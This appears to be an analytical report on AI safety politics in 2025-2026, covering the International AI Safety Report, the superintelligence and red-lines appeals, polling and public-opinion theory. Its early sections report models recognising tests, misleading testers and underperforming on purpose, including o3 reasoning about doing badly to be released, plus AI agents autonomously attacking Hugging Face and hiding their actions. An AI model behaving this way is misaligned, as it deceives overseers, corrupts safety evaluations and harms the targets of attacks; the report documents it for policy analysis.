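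The first edition of the International AI Safety Report said that AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored groups were "exploring" their use. The October 2025 update cited a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 percent. The February 2026 edition included evidence from real attacks. An AI developer had reported that an intruder used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of a break-in, with people intervening only at critical decisions.

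Bengio and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out an entire real-world cyberattack by itself. That remained true for about five months, until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio said that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks".

The executive summary of the first edition mentions only modest progress in AI systems' ability to get around human oversight. In October, Bengio and colleagues described a few studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers. Four months later, they wrote that it had become more common for models to recognise tests.

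One published example of o3's written reasoning discusses whether a task is a test and whether the model should deliberately do badly so that it will be released. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, often with prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't establish how often models do the same thing in ordinary use.

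Even so, this may be the most important of the three changes, because much of the evidence on biological and hacking risks comes from tests. If a model hides what it can do, developers will underestimate both. The problem also affects SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, which rely on companies' own assessments.

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which the report defines as a situation with no clear way of regaining control. Even the Hugging Face attack would not meet that definition.

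### Who backed each edition

| Publication | Countries with a nominee on the panel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First edition, January 2025 | 30 | Commerce Department official |
| Updates, October and November 2025 | 30 | Commerce Department official on the most recent British list, from July |
| Second edition, February 2026 | 29 | None |

The European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations also nominated members throughout. The 29 countries on the 2026 panel, including China, had all been on the 2025 panel, so the United States was the only one to leave. This is easy to miss because the second edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only by including the three international bodies. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), writing on Bengio's website, put the number of countries at 29.

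Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The officials may have disliked the contents, or they may have been acting as part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. The UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* still included an American official almost six months after Trump's inauguration, so the decision was not an automatic result of his return.

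Backing the report commits a government to very little. It nominates someone to comment on drafts and, according to the same British notice, to promote the findings at home. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent any government's views. In July 2025 Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. The 29 nominations are therefore weak evidence that 29 governments feared a catastrophe. The American refusal is more informative, because a government that declines such a small commitment probably doesn't want to be associated with the report.

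American experts continued to contribute to the report after their government withdrew. The second edition's writers included researchers from Stanford, MIT and Harvard, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI was not among the companies listed as reviewers of the first edition.

### What the summits did with it

Britain and France presented the first edition as preparation for the Paris summit. In their joint foreword, Kyle and France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". The declaration issued in Paris the following month, which Britain declined to sign, called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*.

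The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. The emphasis in the summits' names had shifted from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and then to "impact." In September 2025, Axios (2025) predicted that the American approach to the Delhi summit would send a major signal to other countries. The United States then declined to back the report that the summit was supposed to showcase.

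India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and admitted that the world's methods for managing AI risk were immature. He also tied safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, hoped the summit would help shape AI for "inclusive growth and a sustainable future". Neither minister mentioned biological weapons or loss of control, which take up whole chapters of the report they were introducing.

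These priorities are reasonable for a country like India. The International AI Safety Report estimates that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and a government there may worry more about being left out than about superintelligence. But these priorities leave the report without an obvious audience, because it was written for a series of summits about dangerous AI that had since moved on to other subjects.

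### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the United Nations created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its seven subjects include education, the economy, human rights and child safety, so it covers much of what the second International AI Safety Report left out.

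According to Xinhua, the panel also warned that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Bengio said in the press release that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Days later, the UN brought together all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings (2026) said the panel's report informed the dialogue.

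The UN panel is good evidence that the model of a scientific review had spread to many more governments than were at Bletchley, but weaker evidence that concern about catastrophe had spread. Most of the panel's subjects are not catastrophic risks, and the scientist who raised the most extreme risk at its launch already led the International AI Safety Report.

### Preserved or ignored

There is good support for the view that the report preserved shared knowledge while politics changed. Bengio and his colleagues kept publishing through a change of American president and two summits with other priorities, and lost the backing of only one government. They also left a dated record of what scientists knew. The second edition already included a warning to governments about models evading oversight when, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done.

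The opposing view is that leaders could receive the report and ignore it. The best evidence for this is that no law, code or negotiation has clearly relied on it. The second edition discusses the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which all deal with subjects the report covers. But this overlap is weak evidence of influence, because SB 1047 had already combined safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the first full edition appeared, and the report was partly describing rules that other people had written. The Geneva dialogue is the nearest thing to a negotiation based on such a review, and it drew on the UN panel's work.

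The two views are compatible, since the first is about whether the knowledge survived and the second is about whether anyone acted on it. The report has lasted well but does little to bind anyone. It looks more like marginal persistence than early reversal, because it continued a project that governments had begun in 2023 and offers little evidence that any of them became more worried in 2025.

Bengio seems to have decided that reviewing the evidence was not enough. In his September speech to the Security Council, he dropped the report's neutrality about policy and urged the Council to act. He said AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions".

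## The superintelligence statements of late 2025

A year before his speech to the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio asked governments to act. In the autumn of 2025 he signed two public appeals, one for international limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI and one for a ban on superintelligence.

### Two appeals, a month apart

Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio, announced the first appeal at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is prohibited in all circumstances. The organisers gave examples, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI or releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. They did not endorse any particular example, which made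 the appeal easier to sign but left diplomats with the difficult choice of which red lines to adopt.

The second appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, followed on 22 October. It called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea.

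| Appeal | What the signatories asked for | Of whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | AI companies | At least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | No period |
| Red Lines, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement on what to forbid | Governments | No end date, but governments should agree by the end of 2026 |
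| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Nobody by name, though only governments could impose it | Until both conditions hold |

The pause letter would have stopped work that companies were about to do, whereas the October demand concerned a technology that many of its critics thought was years away. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign the pause letter, signed the October statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he argued that if those critics were right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. The proposed prohibition still went much further than the extinction statement, which a company could endorse without changing its plans.

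### Who signed and who did not

About nine-tenths of the signatures collected by July 2026 came in the first ten days. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 on launch day, and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 that evening. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon reported more than 29,000, and the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 late in October. The total was almost 65,000 at the end of that month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By July 2026 it was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

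Anyone could sign, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of what the elite thought. The prominent signatories are better evidence, and they had different kinds of influence. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had scientific authority, but all three had been warning about AI for years. Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, both evangelical leaders, could reach churchgoers, and Moore could also reach the White House. Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the pope, also signed, but he does not speak for the Vatican.

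Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had large audiences on the right. Susan Rice had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen had been the country's most senior military officer under George W. Bush and Obama. They were harder to dismiss as technology activists. The list also included seven former members of Congress from both parties. But former officials no longer have to carry out their recommendations or answer to voters for them.

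Celebrities such as Prince Harry, Meghan, Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am mainly brought publicity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt gave his reasons in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, published by Hardin. He objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and said this was what companies really meant by superintelligence. His reasons were closer to those of the attorneys general than to the concern about loss of control in the statement he signed.

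No serving head of government signed the statement, and neither did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. The most likely explanation is that the new statement demanded a ban on developing superintelligence, which several of their companies had said they intended to build. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign. This was riskier for them than for signatories outside the companies, because they were publicly opposing their employers' plans.

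The Red Lines appeal attracted people closer to power. It launched with more than 200 individual signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers, and 70 organisations, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The list later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, and serving legislators such as Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The Chinese AI company Z.ai and two Beijing research institutes also signed.

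Not every signatory fully agreed with what they signed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the claim that AI would "soon" far surpass people, but had signed because governments had done too little.

### The poll

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its statement to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64 percent opposed developing "superhuman" AI under current conditions. That figure combines 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it with about 34 percent who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16 percent gave ambiguous answers, and 16 percent were in favour.

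Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed based on these results that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent had wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but the other 95 percent included roughly 11 percent who would leave development to normal business processes, as well as everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unsure.

The survey's wording prompted respondents a good deal. They first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and might follow expert-level AI within weeks. The description was not one-sided, since it also listed scientific discoveries and new inventions, and mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks". But respondents also rated a list of dangers that included human extinction, which few would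 otherwise have had in mind. The published order of the questions suggests that they did this before giving their overall view.

A survey without the long description produced a similar result. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 1,509 adults answered a single question between 30 July and 4 August. About 67 percent favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16 percent opposed it. The question was also biased, because it attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no argument against it.

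The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did test a counterargument, that regulation might harm innovation. Respondents found it fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still supported five proposals to regulate AI, none of which was a ban on superintelligence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views about AI's risks and benefits. This does not contradict the institute's poll, because people with mixed views can still want companies to wait.

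The long description therefore probably did not create the majority in favor of caution. The poll does not show how many people would support an actual prohibition once they had heard its drawbacks.

Bryson Gillette also found that 72 percent of the people who knew most about AI's abilities opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least. The test of knowledge included whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so a high score partly reflects having heard safety researchers' warnings, and the gap may not show that knowledge leads to caution. People who described themselves as experts were more willing to let companies proceed.

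### What a prohibition would involve

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the October statement counterproductive and silly, in an exchange that Mowshowitz recounts. Ball objected that it contained no policy, and that its signatories would like it much less if it did. He thought that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with dangerous powers of its own. Sriram Krishnan, still at the White House, agreed.

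Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a first step, since people who know they share a goal can then work out a plan. That is a fair defence of signing, but in making it Alexander conceded that there was no plan yet.

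The institute itself used two definitions of superintelligence. In the statement's introduction, it means AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the launch release it means AI that does so on "most". A prohibition based on the second definition would apply earlier.

Critics also worried that governments would never lift the prohibition. One reader asked Mowshowitz whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Stuart Russell said in the launch release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which uses the word "prohibition" and would leave superintelligence prohibited if scientists agreed it was safe but the public still disliked it.

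The most detailed answer to these objections came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), set out to describe what the October demand could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
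- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers could not publish or pursue work that made general AI more capable, though self-driving cars and other specialised systems could continue.

The restriction on research is the most intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think a compute limit would fail without it because better algorithms would weaken the limit, as they do SB 53's threshold. At the rate of improvement they cite, within a little over four years an unmonitored training run could match one that would be illegal today, and eventually an ordinary computer might be enough to do so.

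Scher and colleagues accept much of the objection about China. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so their plan requires both governments to take part, with inspections, and sanctions or stronger measures against countries that refuse. They admit that neither government is willing to sign the agreement, and that it would give up America's lead, sacrifice some benefits of AI and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They would lift the restrictions after researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, which might take decades.

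Their limit is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would forbid training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Mowshowitz thought the same demand need not slow ordinary AI development for years. Ball was right that the signatories had not agreed on a policy, since two supporters could interpret the demand so differently.

### Whether warnings of extinction move people

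In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. Their most direct evidence was a message test in which existential risk came last of six themes. They also gave psychological reasons, saying that people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite both 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit.

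The psychological research is mostly about other subjects, such as conversations about cancer, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. In the institute's poll, between 61 and 66 percent of respondents called each of six risks a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Possible extinction got 66 percent, as high a share as any other risk, which seems to contradict the message test. But the six shares are so close that the poll, unlike the message test, does not show which danger would make people act.

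The message test ended the day before the October statement appeared, so it could not measure the statement's effect. The statement also had a different aim, as its organisers wanted to make it widely known that many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Knowing this might encourage a politician to speak up, even if few voters noticed the statement.

### Politicians who took up the demand

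Within a year, a few politicians had taken up the October statement. On 25 March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill cited the statement. It came four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

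On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that goes well beyond the October demand. The ban would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. Work on advanced AI would also stop until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

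Sanders and Casar also define superintelligence much more broadly, to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might decide that this definition already covers products on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. Its sponsors were partly trying to make the ban a priority for Democrats who might run for president, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Don Beyer, whom Mowshowitz lists among the October signatories, co-sponsored the more moderate SAFE AI Act.

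On 8 September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. The government declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without the government's help.

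The coalition outside government gained the support of unions, whose members can strike as well as vote, a power that most of the October celebrities lacked. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the backing of the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, among others.

The Red Lines campaign achieved less. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that in September 2026 technology executives urged the United Nations to act. World leaders there called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' words but asked for "practical solutions". By early December, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it sought.

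## What theories of public attention and opinion predict

Most Americans in the October 2025 poll opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. A single poll cannot show whether this opposition is growing or fading, or whether it changes how anyone votes. Three well-known models in political science describe how the public notices a problem, demands action and loses interest. They make different predictions about AI after 2025, and repeated polls can help to choose between them.

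### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs set out the first model in a 1972 essay on ecology, a long passage of which appears in thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). Downs thought that public attention to most domestic problems has little to do with how bad they are. Instead, it goes through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed it.
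2. Often after a dramatic series of events, the public becomes alarmed, and is also confident that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People realise that a solution would be very expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines, because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are bored. By then another problem is usually entering the second stage.
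5. The problem passes into "a twilight realm of lesser attention", and interest returns only now and then.

Downs named three conditions that make an issue likely to fade. First, only a minority suffers much from the problem, usually less than 15 percent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is.

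AI met some of these conditions in 2025. Families who had lost someone after conversations with a chatbot were a tiny minority, and millions of people enjoyed using the same products. Electricity bills and job losses could affect far more people, so interest in them might last longer. Catastrophic risk fits the first condition badly, since nobody has suffered from it yet and nearly everyone would if a catastrophe happened. AI companies also keep releasing new models, which may keep the subject exciting for years.

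Downs observed that the agencies and programmes governments create at the height of public interest almost always survive after that interest fades, and that a problem which has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public never discovered. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of his theory, found that organisational activity peaks at the same time as public concern or just after it. Britain's AI Safety Institute fits both findings rather well. The government created it in 2023, the year public concern about AI jumped, and kept it under another name when priorities changed.

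The model's weakness is that Downs did not say how long each stage lasts, so almost any pattern of attention can be made to fit. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows counted two full cycles for his own example, the environment, but thought the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 had lasted almost a decade. The environment also shows that support can outlast attention. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reported that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named as the biggest, while support for environmental protection remained.

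### Wlezien and the thermostat

The second model is about what people want the government to do. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. He wrote the idea as an equation:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, and P is the amount it has. R, the relative preference, is how much more the public wants than it has. Few people have an exact level in mind, so pollsters cannot observe P* directly, but they can measure R by asking whether the government does too much, too little or about the right amount.

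Suppose that on a scale of AI regulation, 0 means no rules and 10 means the government must approve every model. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Government loosens the rules, preferences stay fixed | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Government loosens the rules, and the public also wants fewer | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Government loosens the rules, and an accident makes the public want more | 8 | 2 | 6 |

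In the second row, demand for rules rises by two points although nobody has changed their mind. If Congress then raised the level of policy to 6, demand would fall to 1, and at 8 it would be −1, meaning the public wanted fewer rules. In the third row, the public and the government have moved together, so a poll would show no change. In the fourth, demand rises by three points, two because of the government and one because of the accident, but the poll would show only the total.

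American welfare spending is a real example of the third row. Wlezien and Soroka (2019) noted in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* that demand for more welfare spending had stayed fairly level while spending rose. If the thermostatic model held, something else must have been raising the amount of spending people preferred.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending from the 1970s to 1991. For each 1 percent rise in defence appropriations, net support for more defence spending (the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much") fell by about 2.7 points. For social programmes it fell by less than 0.2 points, probably because people heard less about those budgets. The defence result rests on only 15 yearly observations. The public reacted to Congress's decisions rather than to the later flow of money, which suggests that news coverage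 mattered. In later work that supports this, Soroka and Wlezien found that newspapers and television give people a good signal of where national policy is heading, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022).

Wlezien also found that Americans' preferred level of defence spending rose with their dislike of the Soviet Union, so a threat can raise P* whatever the government does. The model worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, which mattered less to the public than defence or social programmes. In 2025 AI was closer to space exploration than to defence in how much it mattered to the public.

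### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s, and Thomas Birkland later studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. Officials and the public learn of such an event at about the same time, which gives critics of existing policy a chance to make their case before the people who benefit from it can play the problem down.

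Downs's second stage often begins with a focusing event. His theory also covers the later decline in attention, whereas the idea of a focusing event mainly explains the sudden rise. That idea cannot forecast when an incident will happen, and it is easy to call an incident "focusing" only after it has had an effect.

A film can sometimes draw public attention to a risk as an incident would. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war that made Americans pay more attention to the subject. They think it worked because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of European cities. A film about losing control of AI would have no comparable memories to draw on.

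For AI after 2025, the models differ in both direction and timing.

| Model | Expected direction | Expected timing | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Interest falls from its peak, then returns in bursts | Gradual decline, of no fixed length | Interest that keeps growing for many years |
| Thermostat | Demand for rules rises while Washington loosens them and falls once it tightens them | Gradual, after news of government decisions | Demand that falls during the loosening |
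| Focusing events | Attention jumps | Within days or weeks of an incident | A major incident that few people notice |

### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has run the longest series of American polls with identical wording, asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
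|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The December survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and found almost no change from the year before, so the launch did not immediately alarm people. Over the next seven months, many more people tried chatbots, and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. Concern then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years, a range small enough to be sampling error.

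This fits two of the models poorly. Concern did not fade after 2023, as it would have if Downs's cycle had run quickly, and it did not rise after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the thermostatic model might predict. But Pew's question measures how people feel about AI, while the models describe attention and demand for policy. Someone can remain concerned about AI for years while rarely thinking about it. The survey also cannot test the effect of the Hugging Face attack, because it ended on 28 June 2026, before the attack.

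Testing the thermostatic model requires a different question, repeated every year, about whether the government is doing too much or too little to regulate AI. The closest example in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is a British survey from September 2023, in which 60 percent of respondents thought their government was doing too little and 3 percent thought it was doing too much. The review also cites a survey in which American support for regulation rose from 57 to 66 percent between 2020 and 2022. That was well before the federal government loosened any AI regulation, so people's preferences must have moved for some other reason.

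Dreksler and colleagues warned in April 2025 that the United States had no comprehensive long-running tracker of attitudes to AI, and that small changes in question wording can produce very different answers. They did find that between December 2024 and March 2025, a period that includes Trump's return and Vance's speech in Paris, the share of Americans who felt sceptical about AI rose by eight points and the share who felt excited fell by five. The thermostatic model of public opinion predicts a shift in this direction, but sceptical people do not necessarily want regulation, and the shift may have been a response to the many other news stories about AI that winter.

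Public attention to an issue can fall steeply. AP-NORC (2026) asked Americans in the summers of 2024 and 2026 how closely they followed various issues. The share who followed abortion closely fell from 41 to 24 percent, but the share for inflation and the cost of living only fell from 63 to 60 percent. Downs's first condition would explain the difference, since rising prices hurt nearly everyone. It also suggests that public attention to AI would last longer if AI affected most people's wages or bills than if it seriously harmed a few.

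The best support for the theory of focusing events is the jump in searches for "AI regulation" after the chatbot suicides made news in August 2025. The extinction statement caused no such jump, although it came from eminent people, and was evidently much less effective at drawing public attention than the death of one teenager. The death also directed attention to children's safety, so the jump helped the campaign for chatbot rules more than the campaign against superintelligence.

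Pew Research Center (2026) reported in August that concern over job losses was rising, while general concern about AI was level. This somewhat supports the interpretation that people were worried about something other than catastrophe.

### Missing party cues

The thermostat works only if people know roughly what the government is doing, and most people do not follow policy closely. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Thermostat* that voters instead go by which party holds the White House, assuming that Democrats are expanding government and Republicans are shrinking it. Many people thought of Barack Obama's health law as very liberal because Democrats had passed it, although its central feature came from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

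Coggins and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0, the most liberal policy, to 100, the most conservative. Democratic governments put policy at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of voters want policy below 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third above 70. When a Republican replaces a Democrat as president, the middle third switches from wanting less government to wanting more. The share wanting more government doubles from one-third to two-thirds, even though no one's underlying views have changed. If both parties put policy at 50, a new president would not change that share. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the thermostat fails on issues where the parties' positions are mixed, confused or short-lived.

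AI was such an issue in 2025. Vance and Sacks promoted the technology while Hawley and Bannon attacked it, Democrats had hardly protested about Paris, and the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. California tightened its rules while the federal government loosened its own. A voter would have struggled to tell whether AI policy had become stricter.

The cues were still weak a year later. In a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error, while Democrats led on every other issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). After the midterms, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expected the winning party to divide over AI.

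Voters had a somewhat clearer idea of the president's position. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 55 percent thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, 13 percent thought the reverse, and 32 percent were unsure. When asked for their own priority, 76 percent chose safety, including 73 percent of Republicans. So by late 2026 about half the electorate had the information that the thermostatic model requires, and most voters wanted a different priority from the one they thought Trump had. Trump had called warnings of extinction a "hoax" only days before the survey, and voters might have been less sure of his position in a quieter month.

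Party loyalty may have affected opinion in a way that doesn't show in the national average. In a Pew analysis reprinted by prorevnews (2026), 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Republicans' concern had fallen nine points since 2023, while Democrats' had grown steadily. In Wlezien's account, different groups mostly move in the same direction when policy changes. Here they moved in opposite directions, perhaps because Republicans became more comfortable with a technology their own president was promoting. The comparison starts in 2023, though, so some of the Republican decline could have happened under Biden.

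Coggins and colleagues also say that an event such as a war, a depression or a social movement can change what people want in absolute terms, whoever is in power, and that the new view then outlasts changes of government. The national Pew figures fit this pattern better than a cycle or a thermostat, because they rose once and stayed up under presidents of both parties. But the best examples of such change are attitudes to race, women's equality and gay rights, which moved over decades, and six surveys in five years are too few to put AI in the same group. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, a later book by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, predicts that voters will keep judging policy by the party in the White House even when another party controls Congress, though less strongly. If the parties take opposite sides on AI in 2027, demand for regulation should therefore keep rising until the president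 signs a law or leaves office.

### Preference and salience

A preference is the side a person takes on an issue, and salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others. On AI, there was a very large gap between the two.

Public opinion on AI was lopsided. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 voters and found that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, although voters did not see those losses as an immediate threat. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly.

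AI had very low salience among voters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that less than 0.5 percent of voters in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The economy came first with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3 percent picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. The two figures are compatible because the first poll asked an open-ended question about people's own vote, while the second asked about the country's problems.

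Polling after the election gave a similar result. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the reasons for people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

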